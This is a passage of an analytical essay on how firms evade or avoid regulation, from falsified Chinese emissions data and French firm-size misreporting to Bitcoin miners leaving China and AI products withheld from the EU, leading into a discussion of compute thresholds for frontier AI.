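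The satellite measures sulphur dioxide over a wide area, so the researchers averaged its readings over a circle 35 kilometres in radius around each plant. Most Chinese power plants stand close to others, and the satellite data can't separate their emissions. The comparison therefore uses only 35 relatively isolated plants, each of which has at least half of the generating capacity within its circle.

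| | Limit cut to 200 | Limit cut to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly observations of isolated plants | 711 | 190 |
| Change in the plants' own readings | −32.5 | −50.9 |
| Change in the satellite's readings | −20.8 | +0.4 |

The changes are in log points, which are close to percentages when small but exaggerate large falls. In ordinary percentages, the plants' own readings fell by about 28 percent under the milder limit, and the satellite's fell by about 19 percent. Under the strict limit, the plants' readings fell by about 40 percent while the satellite's hardly moved.

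The plants' reports and the satellite data normally differ somewhat, because the satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from neighbouring plants. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70 percent of the local capacity, the two sources showed almost identical falls under the milder limit, at 26.8 and 27.0 log points. The satellite can evidently detect a real reduction where one plant dominates its area. Under the strict limit, the plants reported a larger reduction, but the satellite detected none.

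### Falsified readings or something else?

Managers in the strict regions may have falsified their data or left out the worst hours, and gaps in the records give some support to this suspicion. Plants sometimes stopped publishing data for a few weeks and explained that their pollution controls were not working properly. After the deadline, plants in the strict regions reported substantially better compliance when they resumed publishing than before the gap, while readings in the milder regions changed little. Repairs could also explain the improvement, though it is odd that they helped only where the limit was strict.

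Plants may instead have run their dirtier boilers harder where those boilers had no monitor. The published readings would then be accurate even though the air was no cleaner. This would be evasion if the law required a monitor on those boilers, and a workaround if it didn't. The satellite readings would look the same if plants had falsified their data. Karplus and colleagues did check whether other nearby factories had become dirtier and cancelled out a real improvement, and found no sign of it.

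The result also rests on very few plants, since the 190 observations in the strict regions are equivalent to about six plants followed for the whole period. The satellite measurements there are consistent with anything from a fall of about 19 log points to a rise of about 20. If they had tracked the plants' reports as closely as they did under the milder limit, they would have shown a fall of about 33, which is outside that range. But the reported fall of 51 is also very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 4 to 98. A modest real reduction, somewhat exaggerated in the reports, and no reduction at all would fit the data equally well.

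The method is also better at detecting a sudden change than a gradual one. It compares each plant with itself within the same calendar year, and only 2014 has months on both sides of the deadline. A plant that installed better equipment during 2015 would therefore not count as a success for the rule. Over the whole period, the simple average of the satellite readings fell by 19 percent in the strict regions and 16 percent in the milder ones. Those averages also reflect weather, seasons and other sources of pollution, so they don't show that the plants complied. Still, given the drop, it would be unwise to conclude that the air in the strict regions never improved.

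The MIT Energy Initiative's *Tracking emissions in China*, a short summary of the research, says that some firms "may have falsified" their measurements, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Many plants violated the limit openly, which is not evasion. In the strict regions, about half of the hourly readings published after the deadline were above the limit, and nearly half of the plants were still not complying in June 2016. The worst performers were mostly small plants that supplied heat as well as power and answered to county governments. Karplus and colleagues suggest that plants with small, old boilers may have found the necessary equipment too costly or difficult to install, which is the pattern deterrence theorists expect.

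The study doesn't show whether the limit of 50 was too strict, in the sense that a milder rule would have prevented more harm. Plants in the strict regions averaged 89 milligrams before the deadline, so most of them could probably have met a limit of 200 without any changes. Even if the strict limit had no real effect in 2014, the milder one might have had none there either. A limit of 70 or 80 might have done better than both, but nobody tried it. The study therefore shows that reports became less reliable where the rule was strictest, but it doesn't confirm the restraint view.

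### Cars that pass the test

Car makers have had a different opportunity to evade limits, because regulators traditionally measured emissions in a laboratory rather than on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The pollution controls worked fully during a test but much less well on the road, where the cars could release up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted using the software.

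Fuel consumption is a less clear-cut case. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official fuel use of European cars with their fuel use on the road, and found that the gap had grown dramatically under Europe's carbon rules. Manufacturers could widen the gap without cheating, because the test procedure left them some freedom in how to prepare a car. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that buyers may benefit on balance, since a manufacturer that games the test saves money and passes some of it on in lower prices. Everyone else is harmed by the carbon emissions that the rule was supposed to prevent.

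### How bunching is measured

To detect responses to a threshold, economists look for an unusually large number of firms close to it. They divide firms into narrow groups by size, count the firms in each group, and estimate how many there would be without the threshold. They make this estimate either by fitting a smooth curve to the counts at sizes further from the threshold or by using data from years when the threshold didn't exist. If the curve predicts 100 firms with 49 employees and the data contain 160, the excess, called bunching, is 60 firms.

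The method assumes that the number of firms would change smoothly with size if there were no rule. A researcher who estimates this pattern from firms further from the threshold also assumes that the threshold doesn't affect those firms. Neither assumption concerns how a firm came to be in its size group, so if employers supply the figures themselves, the peak looks the same whether the 60 extra firms stopped hiring at 49 or only claimed to.

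### The French firms with 49 employees

French tax returns contain this kind of peak. Far more firms declare 49 employees than 50, and the number of firms remains lower at larger sizes too. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2013), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, took the pattern as evidence that firms stay small to escape the duties that begin at 50. They used it to estimate that the duties cost the French economy less than 1 percent of GDP if wages could adjust freely, and more than 5 percent if wages couldn't fall. In their model, workers lose the most and small firms gain. A later version put the cost at 3.4 percent of GDP, or €92 billion in 2019.

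The duties are a burden for a firm of that size. Under the rules in force in 2015, for example, each of the three elected members of the works council could spend 20 paid hours a month on council work, and the firm had to give the council a room and a budget of 0.2 percent of payroll. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, put the direct cost at tens of thousands of euros for a typical firm, but they doubted that the firms reporting 49 employees were that small.

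French employers report their number of employees in an annex to the tax return. The number doesn't affect the tax bill, so inspectors have little reason to check it. Social security records are much harder to manipulate, because they list the dates and hours of every job, certified payroll software produces them, and errors can lead to heavy fines. When Askenazy and colleagues used these records to recalculate each firm's size by the tax return's definition, the peak at 49 employees disappeared.

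Most firms get the number of employees they declare for tax wrong, even when they have nothing to gain. Only 10 to 20 percent declare the number the researchers calculated, and about half of those just under the 50-employee threshold declare too few. Askenazy and colleagues show that the proportion declaring too few jumps from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold, which points to deliberate misreporting. Firms with 50 employees are especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that the declared number is 49.

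Askenazy and colleagues looked for a pattern of firms declaring too many employees to match the pattern of firms declaring too few, and did not find one. This is evidence against the possibility that the tax returns were accurate and the headcounts recalculated from payroll records were often wrong by one or two. Such errors would blur a real peak at 49 into a smooth curve. They would make some firms with 49 employees appear to have 50, and so to be leaving one out. Because random errors run in both directions, they would also make other firms with 49 appear to have 48, and so to be adding one.

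Misreporting also seems to help firms avoid legal obligations. The share of firms with a works council in the following year jumps from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared workforce passes 49. There is practically no jump when firms are sorted by their real workforce, measured in full-time equivalents. Profit-sharing payments follow the same pattern.

This is odd, because the number on the tax return has no legal bearing on works councils. The duty to have one depends on the full-time equivalent workforce, and in this period it applied to firms that had reached 50 in at least 12 of the previous 36 months. Employees and unions don't have the information to calculate that. A union looking for firms without a works council has to use the public accounts, which repeat the figure from the tax return. The legal definition was intended to be fair, but it was so complicated that whether a firm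 had to set up a works council depended in practice on the number it declared.

If Askenazy and colleagues are right, most of the French peak is evasion rather than avoidance, and the threshold holds back growth less than Garicano and colleagues thought. The high estimates of its cost assume that firms above the threshold obey the law, and many evidently don't. The law's benefits must also be smaller than intended, since employees of the firms that don't obey it have no works council. Firms that misreported did not grow more slowly afterwards than firms of the same real size that declared 50 or more, but the comparison is imperfect because the firms that misreported had already been performing worse for years. The payroll records show no such peak, which is better evidence that few firms really stopped at 49.

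Under a 2019 law, some of the duties, including profit-sharing, begin only when a firm has been above the threshold for five years in a row. This helps firms that grow briefly during a busy period, but it doesn't make the declared number more accurate. Accuracy matters for any threshold that relies on self-reporting, including those for AI developers that calculate their own training compute.

### A threshold that kept firms small

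Thresholds can affect more than paperwork, even if the French evidence alone might suggest otherwise. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) studies a Finnish payroll tax that was higher for firms with more than €50,500 a year of depreciation, the accounting loss in value of machinery and other capital. For the most capital-intensive firms, crossing the threshold added about 2.5 percentage points to the tax rate. The threshold lasted from 1973 until the government abolished it in 2010. The paper estimates that it reduced the number of firms above it by 18 percent, and that the shortage extended to firms with more than eight times the threshold amount.

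They attribute the threshold's long reach to small delays that accumulate. Suppose that without a threshold, 10 percent of small firms become large each year and 20 percent of large firms become small again. In the long run, a third of all firms are large. If the threshold discourages one in five of the firms that would have grown, only 8 percent of small firms become large each year, and the share of large firms settles at 28.6 percent. The number of large firms falls by 14 percent, although the threshold affects the decisions of only 2 percent of small firms in any year. Ordinary bunching studies would miss most of this fall because they treat firms far from the threshold as unaffected.

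Jysmä and colleagues also estimate that the tax reduced employment, capital and value added by about 10 percent in the firms it affected. This figure is less secure, because a standard comparison of firms above and below the threshold, before and after the reform, found almost no effect. The 10 percent comes mainly from correcting for firms that were below the threshold only because it existed, which the standard comparison wrongly counts as unaffected.

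The correction assumes that those firms were, on average, like the other firms below the line. If some were really larger and had only trimmed the depreciation in their accounts, the estimate is too high. But a firm with eight times the threshold amount could hardly have got below the line that way, so the shortage of very large firms suggests that at least part of the response was real. Firms also had more reason than in France to treat the line as a lasting obstacle, because the tax was a continuing cost they couldn't escape by leaving a few employees off a form.

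### American firms and their share values

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American firm must pay an outside auditor to vouch for its internal financial controls if its public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders own, is at least $75 million. Share prices are public, so a firm can't just declare a lower float, but it has some influence over its share price, how many shares exist, and which large shareholders it classes as insiders.

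*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) uses the float that firms reported each year from 1993 to 2015. It counts the firms in each $1 million step of float and fits a smooth curve to the counts between $50 million and $150 million, leaving out the range from $66 million to $83 million. Before the Act, there was no bunching below the threshold. From 2003 onwards, there were 151 more observations just below the threshold than the 1,121 the curve predicted, an excess of about 13 percent. Almost all of the excess came from the years up to 2009.

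Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2021), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, find significant bunching below the $75 million threshold and two others. Crossing $25 million brought fuller disclosure duties, and crossing $700 million ends some exemptions for newly listed firms. They estimate that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed firm 4.1 percent of its market value.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ewens and colleagues tested the $75 million threshold with data from 2003 to 2007, when Dharmapala also found bunching. Their evidence from later years concerns the $700 million threshold, which Dharmapala did not examine. The two studies also measure different things, and a small number of bunching firms can imply a large cost if reducing the float is difficult. Dharmapala says he can't rule this out.

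To put a price on the rules, Ewens and colleagues reason from the largest firm that still bothers to avoid them. In their model, a firm reduces its float by replacing shares with debt, which leaves it with more debt than it would like. Let z be the float that it would otherwise choose, T the threshold, Φ the yearly cost of carrying too much debt, and k the yearly cost of the rules minus any benefit to the firm. A firm stays below the line when

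Φ(z − T) < k.

The largest firm that comes down to the threshold is indifferent between lowering its float and complying with the rules, so its cost of lowering the float, Φ, equals its cost of complying. Φ rises roughly with the square of the reduction. If lowering the float by $1 million costs a firm $10,000 a year, lowering it by $3 million costs about $90,000. So if the largest firm that comes down to $75 million has a natural float of $78 million, the rules must cost about $90,000 a year at that size.

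*Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, the researchers' CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier draft, puts this yearly cost at $26,000 at the lowest threshold, $122,000 at $75 million and $743,000 at $700 million. These figures are 10 to 70 percent lower than those in earlier research and surveys. One reason is that they are net of the rules' benefits to the firm, such as cheaper capital. Another is that firms have an incentive to exaggerate their costs when asked. When regulators can't trust what firms say a rule costs, they may learn more from how far firms go to avoid it.

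But the calculation depends on an assumption about how firms avoid the rule. Ewens and colleagues found that firms just below the thresholds paid out more to shareholders and took on more debt, without changing their investment or the share that insiders owned. They don't claim that this comparison proves cause and effect. Earlier studies that Dharmapala reviews found other methods: some firms cut investment, some released bad news in the quarter when their float was measured, and firms that expected high audit costs counted more shares as belonging to insiders. Reclassifying a shareholder is presumably cheaper than restructuring a company's debts, so if enough firms reclassified shareholders instead, the rules cost less than the model's estimate.

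Cheaper compliance is a more likely reason for the disappearance of bunching after 2009 than the law alone. Ewens and colleagues estimate that the total cost of regulation rose in the first few years after the Act and has fallen since. Ewens also told Columbia Business School that the costs were probably too low for a company to keep managing its float indefinitely, because it eventually wants to grow. Regulators kept extending a temporary exemption for smaller firms until 2010, when Congress made it permanent, which should have made staying below $75 million more attractive.

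Some firms avoid the rules by never listing their shares, and bunching studies can't count these firms. Ewens and colleagues estimate that removing every regulatory cost they measured would have raised a venture-backed firm's yearly chance of going public after 2000 from 0.95 to 1.4 percent. That is an increase of nearly half, but these costs account for only 7.4 percent of the decline in such listings since the 1990s.

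Clearer rules might increase bunching by showing firms exactly where the limit is. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, illustrates this with a simulation of 80 firms that learn by trial and error and copy profitable rivals. The share of firms operating just inside the legal limit was 37 percent under a vague rule and 41 percent under a clear one. In the regulator's measurements, the difference was much larger, 28 percent versus 40 percent, because the clear rule also made those measurements more precise. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, and He doesn't present them as estimates of what real firms do, but they illustrate why a sharper peak in the data needn't mean that conduct has changed by the same amount.

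### What makes a report truthful

In each of these cases, the reliability of the figures seems to depend on the penalty for falsifying them. French employers risked almost nothing by misstating their workforce on a tax return, but faced fines for errors in their payroll records. The American paper mills, whose employees risked prison for falsifying discharge reports, seem to have reported honestly. In China, according to Karplus and colleagues, the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit. A plant that couldn't meet the limit and expected to be punished either way was therefore better off falsifying its data.

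The example of the 100 firms shows why that order of penalties is a mistake. Suppose the standard is 8 units and an automatic monitor reveals every breach, so a firm that breaks the rule openly always pays the fine of 80. Complying costs at most 16, so no firm breaks the rule openly. Now suppose a firm can doctor its readings for 3, with a 10 percent chance of being caught and paying a total penalty of 40. Doctoring the readings then costs 3 + 0.1 × 40, or 7 on average, which is less than even the low-cost firms would pay to comply. All 100 firms therefore doctor their readings, reporting perfect compliance while preventing nothing.

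To stop the high-cost firms from falsifying data, the penalty for it would have to be at least 130, well above the fine for the breach itself. The penalty must be higher because the monitor detects every open breach, while the regulator discovers only one false reading in ten. Automatic monitoring makes honest data more important because it removes the other ways to hide a breach.

Many regulators rely on private auditors to check what firms report, which can fail when the firm chooses and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, the Indian state where extra inspections achieved so little, heavily polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, and that some audits reportedly cost as little as 10,000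 (about $200). For most plants this was less than the required measurements would cost, so some auditors were presumably inventing them.

The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. But everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable, and the regulator barely read them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

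Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit, and randomly chose half of them for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
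- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the standard. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously good result. This is bunching again, but here the researchers could compare the reported pollution levels with independent measurements, which were usually higher.

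The reform made auditors 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both arrangements in the same period, and they reported more truthfully at plants in the reformed group, where the plant could no longer choose or dismiss them and somebody might check their work. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. Average pollution in the reformed group fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from Gujarat's regulator. Better information seems to have worked where extra inspections had not, because it exposed plants to a penalty that the regulator was willing to impose.

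The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because all the plants in the reformed group received the whole package. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year helped by itself. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part, such as assigning auditors at random, could not count on the same result. The reform also requires enough qualified auditors who don't depend on the industry for their other work, and engineers who can repeat a measurement soon after the first one. Both are easier to find for factory chimneys than for frontier AI, which only a few firms understand.

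## Do strict rules drive activity abroad?

Businesses often warn that a strict rule will drive them to a country with a milder one. Economists have tested this warning most thoroughly for pollution, where they call it the pollution haven hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, polluting industries gradually move to countries with weaker environmental rules. For carbon dioxide and other global pollutants, such a move would cancel part of a strict rule's benefit.

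Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the evidence in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* and found that strict rules can harm trade, employment and plant location in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. They also found that these effects are small compared with general trends in production. The table gives some of the estimates they report.

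| Change | Where and when | Estimated response |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution-control spending rises by 1 percent | US industries, 1977–1986 | Net imports rise by 0.4 percent from Mexico and 0.6 percent from Canada |
| Energy-price gap with a trading partner widens by 10 percent | 42 countries, 1996–2011 | Imports from that partner rise by 0.2 percent |
| Hypothetical carbon price of $15 per ton | Energy-intensive US industries | Net imports rise by 0.1 to 0.8 percent |
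| Relative cost of pollution control rises by 10 percent | US states, 1977–1994 | Foreign investment falls by 0.8 percent in manufacturing and 2 percent in chemicals |
| Home county comes under stricter air-quality rules | US multinationals, 1980s and 1990s | Foreign assets rise by 5.3 percent and foreign output by 9 percent |

The last row deserves the most weight. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties whose air fails a federal standard face much tougher rules. Weather strongly affects which counties fail, so other local differences are less likely to explain the result. However, a 9 percent increase in a company's production abroad does not mean that the company has left the country.

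### Why most factories stay

Complying with environmental rules costs most firms too little to justify moving abroad. American paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries each spent about 1 percent of their turnover on compliance in 2005, and the average for all manufacturing was 0.4 percent. As Dechezleprêtre and Sato explain, raw materials, skilled workers, transport and the cost of building a plant can easily matter more to the choice of location. Heavily polluting industries also tend to need a lot of capital, which is more expensive in poor countries, and this offsets the attraction of lax rules there.

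Chemicals, metals, paper and cement are among the industries that respond most, but even there the effects are modest. How easily an industry can move matters as well as how much it pollutes. One study in the review found the effect hard to detect in capital-intensive industries, and warned that an average across all industries understates the effect in "footloose" ones, which can move easily.

Firms are also more likely to move to escape a rule when they don't have to go far. In New York State, a county under the stricter air rules attracted nearly 63 percent fewer relocating plants than other counties, while a study of differences between states found no systematic effect on where new plants opened. A manufacturer that moves to the next county can keep its suppliers and perhaps its workers, so it gives up little by moving.

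Existing plants seldom close because of a strict rule. American plants in counties with stricter rules were less likely to close than plants elsewhere, though they grew more slowly. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that tough requirements for new plants may have protected the old ones from competition. If a strict rule drives industry away, it may do so mainly by changing where companies build new plants, which a count of closures would not show.

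Governments' own caution may partly explain these small effects. If a government exempts the exporters most likely to leave, researchers will observe few departures but won't learn how many would have left without the exemption. In *Environmental Regulations and International Competitiveness*, Cherniwchan, Copeland and Taylor list the failure to account for this kind of policy choice among the literature's past mistakes.

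Lax enforcement may attract firms more than lax standards do. One study in the review found strong evidence that American multinationals' production grew in countries with lax enforcement, as opposed to lax standards. Its measure came from interviews with business executives and so reflects their impressions, but the result is what the deterrence view predicts.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

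Bitcoin miners can relocate much more easily than steelmakers. They run warehouses full of specialised computers, which perform calculations to earn new coins. They need cheap electricity but not nearby customers, and they can ship their machines abroad. This makes mining the closest precedent for how firms might respond to a strict rule on large-scale computing.

China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining peaked at over three-quarters in September 2019, according to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance figures in The Ghana Report's *US leads Bitcoin mining as China ban takes effect*. The Chinese authorities banned mining in June 2021. China's share then fell to effectively zero on Cambridge's mining map, and the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia became the three largest producers, according to Silicon UK's *US, Kazakhstan Take Bitcoin Mining Lead From China*.

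The ban doesn't explain the whole decline. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, showed that China's share of bitcoin mining had dropped sharply before the ban, to 46 percent by April 2021. Some miners may have left early because they expected a ban, but others may have found cheaper electricity or grown faster elsewhere.

Not all the miners who disappeared from the map left China. By January 2022 the map showed China with 21.11 percent of world mining, behind only the United States with 37.84 percent and ahead of Kazakhstan with 13.22 percent. The Cambridge Judge Business School attributed China's return to a sudden increase in covert mining. Miners could hardly have secretly built a fifth of the world's capacity in a few months, so the earlier figure of zero was almost certainly wrong.

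The error came from how Cambridge located the machines. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the proceeds, and some pools give Cambridge data on where their members connect from. According to South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, Chinese miners seem to have used overseas proxies, which made them appear to be abroad, until they felt safe enough to stop. The map therefore overstated how much mining had moved, and may still have done so in January 2022 if some miners were using proxies then. It also leaves out pools that don't share their data.

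The world total is more reliable, because researchers can estimate it from the speed at which the network processes transactions, without knowing where any machine is. It fell by 38 percent after the crackdown. If China had somewhat under half of all mining beforehand, most Chinese miners must have switched off, at least for a while. The total then recovered by 20 percent over July and August. The Cambridge researchers took this as a sign that miners had redeployed some Chinese machines overseas, though some of the recovery may have come from miners who had secretly restarted inside China.

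China's total ban on mining, a mobile activity, thus led to both relocation and evasion. It still more than halved China's share of global mining, so it was useful if the government aimed to reduce mining within its borders. But it did little to reduce mining worldwide, which had reached a new high by early 2022.

### Apps that left Google's store

When a rule applies wherever a firm is based, the firm may be able to escape it only by withdrawing its product. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers any company that processes the personal data of people in the EU, so an app developer cannot avoid it by moving its office outside the EU.

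In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The number available fell from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to about 1.9 million a year later, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 percent. They concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of all apps. Most of these had few users, but some of the apps that developers never launched might have become popular, since popularity is hard to predict. On this basis, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent.

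*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), a critique by researchers at the University of Oxford, suggests that the apps disappeared because Google removed outdated ones. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it carried out its first large removal in 2018. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar drop in its store. Europe also provided less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to have eliminated a third of the store's apps worldwide.

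The critique is persuasive about the apps that left, but less so about the fall in new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. But they had no comparison group of apps outside the GDPR's reach, so something else that affected both stores could have caused the fall.

The developers' accounts suggest a smaller effect. In a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided against launching one. The survey missed developers who had given up entirely, which would make these figures too low, but respondents may have blamed the law for apps that were failing anyway.

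Lawmakers may have been glad to lose some apps, such as any that made money only by selling users' data without consent. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, though this partly continued an earlier trend. The loss is greater when a harmless app disappears because its developer can't afford a lawyer.

### AI products withheld from the EU

Large AI companies have held back several products from the EU, but most became available there within a year. The table lists four well-known cases.

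| Product | Period of absence from the EU | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March to July 2023 | Discussions with privacy regulators |
| Meta's AI assistant | June 2024, when Meta paused the launch, to March 2025 | A request from the Irish privacy regulator to delay training on European users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 to March 2025 | Duties under EU competition law to make its products work with those of rivals |
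| Meta's Llama models that handle images | From September 2024, and still excluded by the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment |

The EU's AI Act was not the stated reason in any of these cases. When Meta announced its decision on Llama in July 2024, it told the news site Axios that its concern was how to train models on Europeans' data under the GDPR. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so these cases can't show how developers respond to those duties.

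Apple and Meta were both in dispute with European regulators, so their explanations also call for some caution. Apple Intelligence reached EU iPhones in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish. Many Europeans would therefore have had to wait for a version in their own language even without the competition law.

Withholding Llama differed from withholding an assistant because anyone can download a Llama model and run it on their own computers. Meta's licence denied the image models to companies and individuals based in the EU, but let Europeans use products that other companies had built with them. European consumers were therefore still exposed to any risks those products carried.

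### Manus moves to Singapore

Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports for users, did move out of China. It was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). After it launched Manus in March 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore.

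China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that moving its headquarters allowed Manus to get round US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms. The company also gained access to advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü*, a Turkish report. The move was a workaround because the same founders went on developing the same product under a different nationality.

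The plan worked until Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion in December 2025. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January, and in March they barred two of the co-founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April 2026, China's main economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to cancel it. By then, Meta had already completed the purchase and built Manus's technology into some of its products.

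Meta undid the deal, although a person briefed on the agency's thinking had told the Financial Times that completed deals are hard to undo, and that the order was more of a warning and a bargaining chip before a summit with the United States. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营* (2026) reported in August that the Chinese technology company Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back. Manus formally became independent again on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

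Beijing reversed the sale, but Manus remained in Singapore. Beijing could reverse the sale because formally leaving China hadn't cut all of the company's ties to the country. The founders could still be stopped at the Chinese border, and Meta presumably had its own reasons not to defy Beijing. The authorities gave little public explanation for the order, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante*, which makes it hard for other Chinese founders to judge what would be safe. Some may now stay in China, while others may leave earlier, before they have anything there that the government could use against them.

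### The American access directive of June 2026

The United States has also restricted who may use an AI model. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

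Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood the government had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The directive applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

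The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). No developer is known to have moved abroad because of them. But the restrictions lasted 18 days, which is too short a time to relocate a company, so this is little evidence of whether a lasting order would drive developers away.

Moving abroad would also have been a poor way to escape the order, because transferring the model to a foreign office would have given foreign nationals access to it, which the order prohibited. A developer that wanted to avoid such orders would have to leave before it had a model worth restricting. But foreign customers could respond at once by choosing a supplier in another country, so such an order may move sales abroad even if no developers move.

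### Rules that follow the product

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to set standards for companies outside its borders. A company that sells in the EU has to meet EU rules wherever it makes the product, so it can't avoid them by moving its factory abroad. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models likewise apply to any company that puts one on the European market, wherever the company is based.

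Suppose a developer earns 100 a year worldwide, 25 of it in a country with a strict rule, and complying with the rule costs 10 a year. If the rule applies to models trained in that country, the developer can train its models elsewhere, keep all its customers and save 10 a year. If the rule applies to models sold there, moving training saves nothing, and the developer can avoid the rule only by giving up the 25 it earns there to save 10. Withdrawal makes sense only for a developer that earns less than 10 there, which may be why small apps are more likely to disappear than large ones.

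Threats to leave a large market therefore deserve some scepticism. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

Bradford also argues that companies often apply the strict standard everywhere, because running two versions of a product is expensive. This holds only when a product is hard to vary by market. Apple and Meta could sell different products in Europe and elsewhere, so their customers in other countries got no benefit from European rules. The effects of a duty to test a model before release are harder to limit to Europe, since a developer that fixes a fault for European users has little reason to put it back for everyone else. The access directive had the reverse effect, because it was a rule about foreigners but Anthropic's response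 also deprived Americans of the product.

The Brussels effect is weakest for a model that a developer never sells. Suppose a company trains a powerful model outside the EU and uses it only to help its own researchers build better models. The company loses no sales by keeping the model off the EU market, and a rule that applies only to models on sale doesn't cover it. The model could still cause harm across borders, for instance if someone stole it or if it attacked other companies' computers.

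The AI Act leaves some doubt about whether it covers such models. Its preamble says that the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) should always be subject to the relevant duties. Even so, the Act only covers models with some link to the European market, and it is unclear what that link would be for a model that nobody in Europe uses.

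A regulator could close part of this gap by allowing a developer to sell any product in its market only if the developer meets certain duties for all its models, including those it uses internally. The developer in the example would then have 25 at stake again. This resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of individual models, though they made it for other reasons. The regulator would still need a reporting duty to learn that the internal model existed, and its inspectors would have no power to enter a data centre in another country.

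The country where the developer trains and uses the model has that power, but a rule there brings back the incentive to move. Its strength depends on whether developers are more like steelmakers or Bitcoin miners. Like a steelworks, a large data centre is expensive to build and hard to abandon, and export limits may keep its chips out of some countries. But a developer can also rent computing power abroad, so it may be able to move a training run without moving the company or its staff.

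## Compute thresholds for frontier AI: can developers stay below the line, and would they?

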